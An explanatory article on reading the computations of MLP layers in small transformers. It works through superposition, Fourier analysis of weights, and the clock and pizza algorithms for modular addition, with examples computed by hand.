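# Reading the computations of MLP layers from the weights of small transformers

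## What it means to read an MLP layer as an algorithm

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It consists mostly of alternating attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in these layers, but nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program.

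Attempts to read MLP layers as algorithms have mostly failed. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, and *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) still describes them as among the least understood parts of the architecture. In a handful of small networks, though, researchers have derived an explicit procedure from an MLP layer's weights. How much the procedure explains varies considerably from case to case.

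### The layer as a sum over neurons

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This is the starting value of a running vector at each position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

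An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream x by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix. The same calculation splits into separate neurons:

MLP(x) = σ(r₁ · x) w₁ + σ(r₂ · x) w₂ + … + σ(rₙ · x) wₙ

Neuron i has a read vector rᵢ, which is one row of the input matrix, and a write vector wᵢ, which is one column of the output matrix. The dot product rᵢ · x is the neuron's pre-activation, and it is large when the stream points in the direction of rᵢ. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation. The layer then applies σ to get a single number, the activation, and adds wᵢ multiplied by that number to the stream. In most of the small networks that researchers have read, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan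 and Kalita, 2026) describes the MLP layers of three Llama-3 language models in the same way, calling the read vector the "key" and the write vector the "value".

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that a lot of later work builds on. The network's residual stream has 128 dimensions, and its MLP layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector, so the layer has 1,024 vectors, or 131,072 weights before biases. The sum over neurons is exact, but it only restates those weights. An algorithm would have to be much shorter and connect the vectors to the task.

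### Why attention-only networks could be multiplied out

Elhage and colleagues made their early progress by leaving MLP layers out. In a transformer with one attention layer and nothing else, nearly every step from tokens to logits is a matrix multiplication. The exception is the attention pattern, the set of numbers that fixes how much each position takes from each earlier one. Suppose one runs the network, records the pattern and holds it fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the product of the layers expands into a sum of paths:

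logits at position n = U E tₙ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(n, j) U Mₕ E tⱼ

Here tⱼ marks which token stands at position j, E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. Aₕ(n, j) is the attention that head h, one of several units working in parallel in the layer, pays from position n to position j. Mₕ is the matrix by which that head transforms what it moves. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

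Each term is one route from a token to the logits. The first, U E, is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and it records which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The table U Mₕ E gives the effect on every logit when head h attends to a given token. One can compute these tables without running the network on text, and they also reveal its mistakes. For example, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. This is because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and another links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but none links "in" to "mind".

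Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the network to understanding a giant linear regression, where no algorithmic mystery remains but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table has 2.5 billion entries.

The same multiplication works for part of an MLP layer. With attention fixed, each pre-activation is still a linear function of the tokens, so rᵢ · E t gives the direct effect of token t on neuron i. If the layer is the network's last, U wᵢ gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit. Products like these are called virtual weights. They give the direct effect of one unit on another and are found by multiplying the matrices between them. But σ is applied between the neuron's input and output, and σ(u + v) does not generally equal σ(u) + σ(v), so one cannot trace the paths that enter a neuron separately through to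 its output.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to show the damage. Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1. The first neuron has pre-activation a + b and adds its activation to the output. The second has pre-activation a + b − 1 and adds −2 times its activation.

| a | b | First neuron after ReLU | Second neuron after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
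| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Switching a on raises the output by 1 if b is off and lowers it by 1 if b is on, so a has no single effect on the output. Multiplying the weights along each of the two paths from a to the output and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. Without ReLU, this would be the effect of a whatever the value of b, but in this network it is correct only when b is 1.

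We can recover linearity by splitting the inputs into cases according to which neurons are on. Within each case, ReLU either passes a neuron's value through or replaces it with zero, so the matrices can be multiplied together again. The example needs three cases, but a layer with hundreds of neurons can need as many cases as there are inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on modular addition, which in their case wraps around at 113 as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A description with a separate case for each input would be no shorter than a table of the answers.

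*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares linear and ReLU networks by the number of parameters needed to describe them. A chain of k linear layers, each an m-by-m matrix, collapses into one such matrix, so m² numbers describe it at any depth. With ReLUs between the layers, the description takes about km² numbers. For ten layers of width 100, that is 100,000 numbers instead of 10,000.

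### Features, and neurons with several meanings

The two-neuron example was easy partly because we already knew what its inputs meant. In a trained network, we have to find out what the stream contains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual assumption that the network represents properties of the input, or features, as directions in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Some features need more than one dimension, such as the circles in the next part of this section.

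The residual stream has no special set of axes, because one could rotate it, rotate every matrix to match, and get the same outputs. But σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that each neuron represents one feature. This is sometimes the case. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a network, trained so that most of its weights are zero, in which two neurons of the first MLP layer handle quotation marks. The first is positive on either kind of opening mark, and the second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to choose the mark that closes the string.

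Ordinary language models look much worse. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts an older experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

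The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂, unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent. If p is 0.05, this pair of ReLUs recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Three features fit in a plane in a similar way, at angles of 120° to one another. A single active feature of size t gives readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0. If all three features are equally active, their vectors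 cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

People often confuse superposition with polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes, rotating them by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular. Undoing the rotation restores one feature per neuron.

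Both make weights harder to read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. Writing an MLP layer as a sum over neurons already decomposes it, but in language models this is usually the wrong decomposition. Overlapping features also produce interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions.

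### Waves on a circle

Several of the best-understood MLP layers do arithmetic that wraps around, and their features are positions on a circle. Each number a from 0 to p − 1 sits at the angle 2πka/p, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times you go round the circle when counting from 0 to p. With p = 4 and k = 1, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 sit at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Adding numbers then means adding their angles. For example, 3 + 2 becomes 270° + 180° = 450°, which is the same position as 90°, so the answer is 1.

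In coordinates, adding the angles α and β takes an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each term multiplies a function of one input by a function of the other. A linear map cannot do that, so some nonlinear part of the network has to substitute for the multiplication. For an MLP layer, we need to explain how a few hundred ReLUs do this.

We can find such circles in a matrix with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus waves of different frequencies. For example, the list 3, 1, −1, 1 for a = 0, 1, 2, 3 has an average of 1, which is the constant. To find how much of the wave cos(90° · a) the list contains, we multiply it by the wave's values 1, 0, −1, 0, add the products to get 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, and scale by 2/p = 2/4 to get 2. The other waves have coefficient 0, so the list equals 1 + 2 cos(90° · a), which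 describes all four numbers with just two, the constant and the coefficient.

Most lists do not shrink like this. For example, the list 1, 0, 0, 0 equals ¼ + ½ cos(90° · a) + ¼ cos(180° · a), which uses every available frequency. For p = 113, the transform gives a constant plus a cosine and a sine coefficient for each of 56 frequencies. That makes 113 numbers, as many as in the original list, so the transform discards nothing. The transform is informative about weights because a matrix that can be written almost entirely with a handful of those frequencies is unlikely to be due to chance. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency add up to one shifted wave, and the shift is called the wave's phase. For example, cos θ + sin θ = √2 cos(θ − 45°), which has a phase of 45°.

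### Four levels of explanation

Claims to have understood an MLP layer differ in depth. We distinguish them using the scale below, which is not standard in the field.

1. Which layer does the work.
2. Which features go into the layer and which come out.
3. How the neurons turn the one into the other.
4. A bound on the layer's error, or a working replacement for it, from that account alone.

For the two-neuron example, level 1 is knowing that deleting the layer ruins the output. Level 2 adds that the layer takes a and b and computes whether they differ. At level 3, we also know that one neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the other subtracts 2 when both are on. Someone at level 4 could write the weights from the level 3 description, or work out without running anything that changing the write weight from −2 to −1.9 changes the output by at most 0.1.

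The steps between levels are easy to skip. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that information decoded from a network need not affect its behaviour, and that showing a component matters does not show what it does. For instance, when researchers delete an attention head, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect depends on the rest of the network as well as the head. Level 4 includes the words "from that account alone" to rule out a different mistake. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about single features on their own six-step scale, note that a substitute can preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing the original computation, so a replacement fitted to the layer's outputs may work well but explain very little.

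Authors have used "fully reverse-engineered" and similar phrases for levels 2, 3 and 4. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" of their modular-addition network. Yip and colleagues replied that the earlier work had found the features on either side of the MLP layer but left the layer a black box, which is level 2. This is slightly unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also fitted simple formulas to the activations of most neurons, but a fit to activations does not explain how the ReLUs produce the result.

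Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, claimed to "completely reverse engineer" networks that combine permutations of five or six objects. Their account describes how the network computes, so it aims at level 3, but another team had already described a different algorithm for the same problem. Less than a year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reported structure that both teams had missed. They converted their fuller description into a proof that guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, which reaches level 4 for those networks.

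Several kinds of evidence support such claims, and some support stronger conclusions than others. Researchers can inspect the weight matrices for structure, often after a Fourier transform. They can also compare networks trained on the same task to separate what recurs from the accidents of a single training run. A proof can establish a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input, but only if the explanation it relies on captures real structure. Theories of training address why the learning process would produce these weights. In larger models such as GPT-2, most of the evidence comes from intervention, in which researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. On its own, this tends to settle levels 1 and 2. Researchers can also write a layer's weights by hand and check that it works, which proves that the architecture can run the algorithm but not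 that any trained network does.

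## Reading the weights of a network trained on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that receives three tokens, "a b =", and has to output a + b modulo 113 at the equals sign. For a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150, so the correct answer is 37. The network has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one MLP layer of ReLU neurons, and it uses no layer normalisation.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each of the 40,000 training steps used all the training pairs and applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly, so that weights that aren't useful fade away. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorising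 the training pairs doesn't help with new ones, so the final weights had to contain some general method for adding.

### Addition by multiplying waves

The method uses the circles described earlier. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. The network then works in four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
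2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output matrices turn those two numbers into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c.
4. The logit of c is the sum of these cosines over a few frequencies.

The network can do step 1 with a table lookup. The embedding has a separate entry for each token, so it can store any function of a, including a sine.

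The identities behind step 2 come from rotating a point. The point at angle α is (cos α, sin α), which is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1). Rotating by β moves (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The rotated point is therefore

(cos α cos β − sin α sin β, sin α cos β + cos α sin β).

But this point sits at the angle α + β, so its coordinates are also cos(α + β) and sin(α + β). With α = wa and β = wb, we get

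cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For step 3, take α = w(a + b) and β = −wc. Changing the sign of an angle leaves its cosine alone and flips its sine, so

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights, so step 3 is linear. Step 4 is also linear. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

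A case with p = 5 is small enough to work by hand. Take k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, so the answer should be 2. The angles are 3 × 72° = 216° and 4 × 72° = 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

This is the point at 144°, where the number 2 sits. Step 3 compares it with each of the five numbers:

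| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The next-best answer scores only 0.309, well below the right one. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives a much smaller margin, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. At frequency 14, it is the answer 8 places from the right one, since 8 steps cover 112/113 of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives that same answer a score of −0.990, so adding the two waves removes the near-tie. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and an answer 8 places away would score about 1.4.

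### What the matrices contain

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically with a and b, which led them to take Fourier transforms of the weights. Each of the embedding's 128 dimensions is a list of 113 numbers, one per input. Only six of the 56 available frequencies had any noticeable size in these lists. The later layers made significant use of five of the six, called the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

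The next matrix to read is the neuron-logit map, which takes the 512 neurons straight to the logits. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the MLP layer's output matrix gives this map, which has 113 rows and 512 columns. Column i lists the direct effect of neuron i on each answer. The residual stream also carries the attention layer's output past the MLP layer to the unembedding, but deleting that route left accuracy unchanged, so the logits depend almost entirely on the neurons.

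This map has approximately rank 10, meaning that ten directions in the space of activations account for nearly all of it. If m is the list of 512 activations, then

logit of c ≈ Σₖ [cos(wₖc) (uₖ · m) + sin(wₖc) (vₖ · m)]

where the sum runs over the five key frequencies, and uₖ and vₖ are fixed lists of 512 weights. What this formula leaves out has less than 0.55% of the size of the full matrix. So the output matrices do contain the cosines and sines of c that step 3 needs.

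For the rest of the algorithm to hold, uₖ · m has to be proportional to cos(wₖ(a + b)), and vₖ · m to sin(wₖ(a + b)). At frequency 14, the first of these dot products came out at roughly

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The coefficients are almost equal in magnitude and have opposite signs, as in the addition identity. Replacing both terms with 44.1 cos(w(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance. The same kind of replacement explains slightly more for the other nine directions, up to 98.2%. The logits form a table of 113³ (about 1.4 million) numbers. A sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of their variance.

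The ten directions come from multiplying weights together, while the dot products come from running the network on every input. The dot products therefore establish what the MLP layer outputs, but not how it computes those outputs.

### Single neurons, and attention that multiplies

Nanda and colleagues also fitted a formula to each neuron's activation. The formula combines a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of an a-wave with a b-wave, all at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), it explains more than 85% of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and the groups stay separate in the neuron-logit map. For example, the columns for the 44 neurons with frequency 14 contain almost nothing except cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency.

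An earlier write-up of the same project gives one of these formulas in full. In Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the product terms of neuron 0, at frequency 42, are in proportion

36 [sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)] − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb).

Using the identities, we can rewrite this as

36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)).

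So the neuron's output depends on the difference a − b as well as the sum, and its formula has large terms in a alone and b alone. These unwanted terms cancel only when the neuron-logit map adds up many neurons.

The MLP layer does not do all of the multiplying. An attention head at the equals sign takes a share A of its output from the first number and almost exactly 1 − A from the second. If v(a) is what it copies from the first, its output is

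A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½ [v(a) + v(b)] + (A − ½) [v(a) − v(b)].

In this network, A − ½ is close to a wave in a minus the same wave in b, so the last term multiplies waves by waves. Two of the four heads form products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel, and together they only make the waves in the residual stream larger. The ReLUs therefore have to supply the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

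### Ablations

To check the reading, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their formulas and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
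| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the most informative, because the network does worse than guessing without ten directions out of 512. The improvements in the third and fourth rows suggest that what the formulas leave out is mostly noise that hurts performance. They also mean the formulas describe a network that performs slightly better than the real one.

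Four more training runs gave the same result with different frequencies, three or four in each. Nanda and colleagues then varied the modulus, the depth and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The fit was sometimes worse. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, answered over 99.95% of the test pairs correctly but had only two key frequencies. The sum of cosines explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits, so something else must have contributed to them. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, spread their embeddings over many more frequencies.

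The reading also revealed something that accuracy did not. Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies from the logits at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 the damage from this deletion grew steadily, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was therefore already shifting from memorised answers to waves well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. (Why training favours waves in the first place is a separate question.)

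### How adding and rectifying can produce a product

A ReLU neuron adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, which does not look much like multiplication. Nanda and Lieberum give a useful example:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The last term is a product. We can see where it comes from by setting each cosine to its extreme values:

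| cos(wa) | cos(wb) | Sum before ReLU | After ReLU | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.53 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

Before the ReLU, raising cos(wa) from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the neuron's value, whatever the value of b. After the ReLU, the same change adds 2 if cos(wb) is 1 but only 0.5 if cos(wb) is −1, because the neuron is off for part of that range. The effect of a therefore depends on b, which a product term can express. The approximation is rough, with errors of about a quarter at three of the four corners. A full account would have to show that such errors cancel across the layer.

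### Neurons that square

That calculation is much easier if the neurons square their inputs. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, removed the attention layer and the residual stream, replaced ReLU with x², and wrote down weights that solve the task. Each neuron has a frequency, which determines w as before, and two random phases φ and ψ. Its input weights are cos(wa + φ) for a and cos(wb + ψ) for b, and its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ).

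Call these three angles A, B and C. We need two more identities, both of which follow from the formula for cos(α + β). Adding it to the matching formula for cos(α − β) cancels the sines and gives cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β). Setting α = β gives cos² α = ½ + ½ cos 2α. The neuron's activation is then

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The last two terms come from the cross term 2 cos A cos B, which is the product we were after. Multiplying the activation by the write weight cos C splits all but the first term in two:

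| Part of the activation | Contribution to the logit of c | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos C | φ + ψ |
| ½ cos 2A | ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2A + C) | φ − ψ and 3φ + ψ |
| ½ cos 2B | ¼ cos(2B − C) + ¼ cos(2B + C) | ψ − φ and φ + 3ψ |
| cos(A + B) | ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C) | 0 and 2φ + 2ψ |
| cos(A − B) | ½ cos(A − B − C) + ½ cos(A − B + C) | −2ψ and 2φ |

Of these nine waves, only ½ cos(A + B − C) has no phase left over, because φ + ψ in A + B cancels φ + ψ in C. It equals ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the algorithm needs. The other eight have a phase that varies at random from neuron to neuron, so they are positive about as often as negative. Summed over N neurons of one frequency, the useful wave grows in proportion to N while the others typically grow on the order of √N, so in a wide enough layer the useful wave is much larger than the rest.

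Gromov's network uses every frequency, which makes the final sum simple. In the p = 5 example, the scores for the wrong answer c = 1 at frequencies 0 to 4 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, which add up to 0. The right answer scores 1 at each frequency, so its total is 5.

With evenly spaced phases, the cancellation can be exact for a handful of neurons. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, prove this for squaring neurons that use the same phase for a and b, so that ψ = φ. Any number of neurons above four is enough. But the table shows that φ − ψ is then zero as well, so two more waves survive, cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C). Adding them to the useful wave gives, for each neuron,

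cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor does not depend on c, so the correct answer still has the largest logit when the modulus is odd, though sometimes by a very small margin. With modulus 67 and frequency 1, the factor is about 0.0005 when a and b are 33 apart. A similar dependence on a − b is characteristic of the pizza algorithm, which some transformers learn.

### From squares back to ReLU

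Gromov found that the same weights work with ReLU if the layer is wider, but had no proof. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) compared ReLU with squaring for p = 97, averaging over 40 random choices of phases. With 96 neurons, squaring gave 99.65% accuracy and ReLU 58.5%. With 512 neurons, ReLU reached 99.99%. Swaroop also proved that the ReLU version becomes perfect as the width goes to infinity, by showing that the average neuron adds more to the right answer than to any other.

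Experiments with other nonlinear functions support the idea that the square is what matters. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks with four choices of σ. With no nonlinearity, the network could barely fit the training pairs, and with tanh, an S-shaped function, it did very poorly on new ones. It generalised well with either the square or ReLU. Near zero, tanh(x) is x − x³/3 plus smaller terms, so it has no x² term to produce the cross term. ReLU has no such expansion at zero, but it equals x/2 + |x|/2, and |x| can stand in for x² because both rise on either side of zero.

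None of this shows that trained networks use Gromov's formula. Yip and colleagues objected that Gromov had shown little more than that each trained neuron has roughly one frequency. He had also found that the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as the cancellation requires, so his evidence was somewhat stronger than they suggested. Swaroop confirmed this relation in ReLU networks but found that their input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between two levels, than to cosines.

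Swaroop then tested the formula more directly by replacing all 291 weights of each of the network's 256 neurons with ideal cosines, keeping only one frequency and three phases per neuron. The resulting network scored 99.96% on held-out pairs, compared with 99.98% for the original. This comes close to a level 4 replacement, at least for a network without attention. The same procedure shows why accuracy alone is weak evidence. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the trained network scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, but a replacement with square input waves and cosine output waves scored 95.8%. The waves were clearly present in the weights, but this replacement cannot fully describe the network because it succeeds where the network fails.

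### What inspection left undone

The reading of the transformer's MLP layer stopped at level 2 because nobody had derived the products in its neurons from the read vectors and the ReLU. Nanda and Lieberum called the details "highly convoluted" and left them to an appendix. In a later review of the work, Nanda acknowledged that the team did not fully understand some of them.

The network is hard to read partly because Fourier transforms suit every matrix in it but not the ReLU. A matrix remains a matrix when we rewrite its inputs as waves. ReLU acts on one neuron's value at one input at a time, so following it means converting the waves back into values, setting the negative ones to zero, and converting the result into waves again. Squaring two waves produces the short list in the table above, but applying ReLU to them also produces waves at three, four and more times the original frequency,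 which Gromov's algebra does not cover.

One can always check the layer by running it on all 12,769 inputs and seeing whether it outputs the right waves, but Yip and colleagues point out that this takes as much work as it would without an explanation. They derived the output of a ReLU layer in a related transformer by treating the sum over its neurons as an approximate integral.

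## Comparing networks: one task, several MLP computations

In the network that Nanda and colleagues read, attention makes some of the products of waves and the MLP layer makes the rest. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and mixed each head's attention pattern M with a fixed one:

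M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

J is a matrix of ones, and α is what Zhong and colleagues call the attention rate. Attention is learned as usual at α = 1 and constant at α = 0, where each head just adds up what it copies from the two inputs. (Yip and colleagues later reversed this scale, using 0 for learned attention.) Networks at both ends of the scale could reach 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

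### The clock and pizza algorithms

Zhong and colleagues gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which multiplies the coordinates of two points on a circle to add their angles. They called the new one "pizza". With w = 2πk/59 for a key frequency k, it has four steps:

1. The embedding places a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point at angle w(a + b)/2.
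3. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| times the point at angle w(a + b).
4. The output matrices compare this with every answer c, whose logit becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Step 2 is linear, so constant attention can do it. For example, with modulus 5 and k = 1, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°, a distance of 0.81 from the centre. Doubling 252° gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the angle of the correct answer, 2. The pair 0 and 2 has the same answer, and its midpoint is at 72°, directly opposite the first. Doubling 72° also gives 144°. So the midpoints for each answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

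Doubling an angle takes a nonlinear function, but absolute values are enough, and two ReLUs make an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which is exact at multiples of 45° and never off by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| approximates the cosine that step 3 needs, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the sine. That makes four absolute values, or eight ReLU neurons per frequency. For 3 and 4, the midpoint (−0.25, −0.77) becomes (−0.52, 0.35). This point lies at 146°, still closest to the 2 at 144°.

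In a related trained network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons that act on one circle. They wrote out all 44 read vectors, biases and write weights for one output direction, evaluated the sum for midpoints at every angle t, and got a curve close to 8 cos(2t + 2). The added 2 is only a rotation, so these neurons do double the angle. But the curve does not explain why 44 irregular ReLUs add up to a clean cosine. Yip and colleagues raised this objection to both Zhong and colleagues' analysis and Nanda and colleagues'.

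### Inputs on which the pizza is weak

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| shrinks every answer's score when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 the factor is only 0.027 for a pair 29 apart.

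Using several frequencies helps because each is weak on different pairs. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely has three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. They are weakest when a and b differ by 26, 10 and 2 respectively. When Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embedding except one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero at certain differences a − b. (The network also has fainter circles at related frequencies, which help with the near-opposite pairs.)

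Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are the same. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing cos(wa) is proportional to cos(wb) and vice versa, so the gradients usually differ.

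*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
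| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main directions of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity is weak evidence that a constant-attention network runs the pizza algorithm. Constant attention adds the two inputs before the MLP layer, so almost any algorithm would have symmetric gradients there. A more direct test is to compare the logits with the two algorithms' formulas. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock formula would fit well, explaining about 80% of the variance, even if the network ran the pizza algorithm perfectly.

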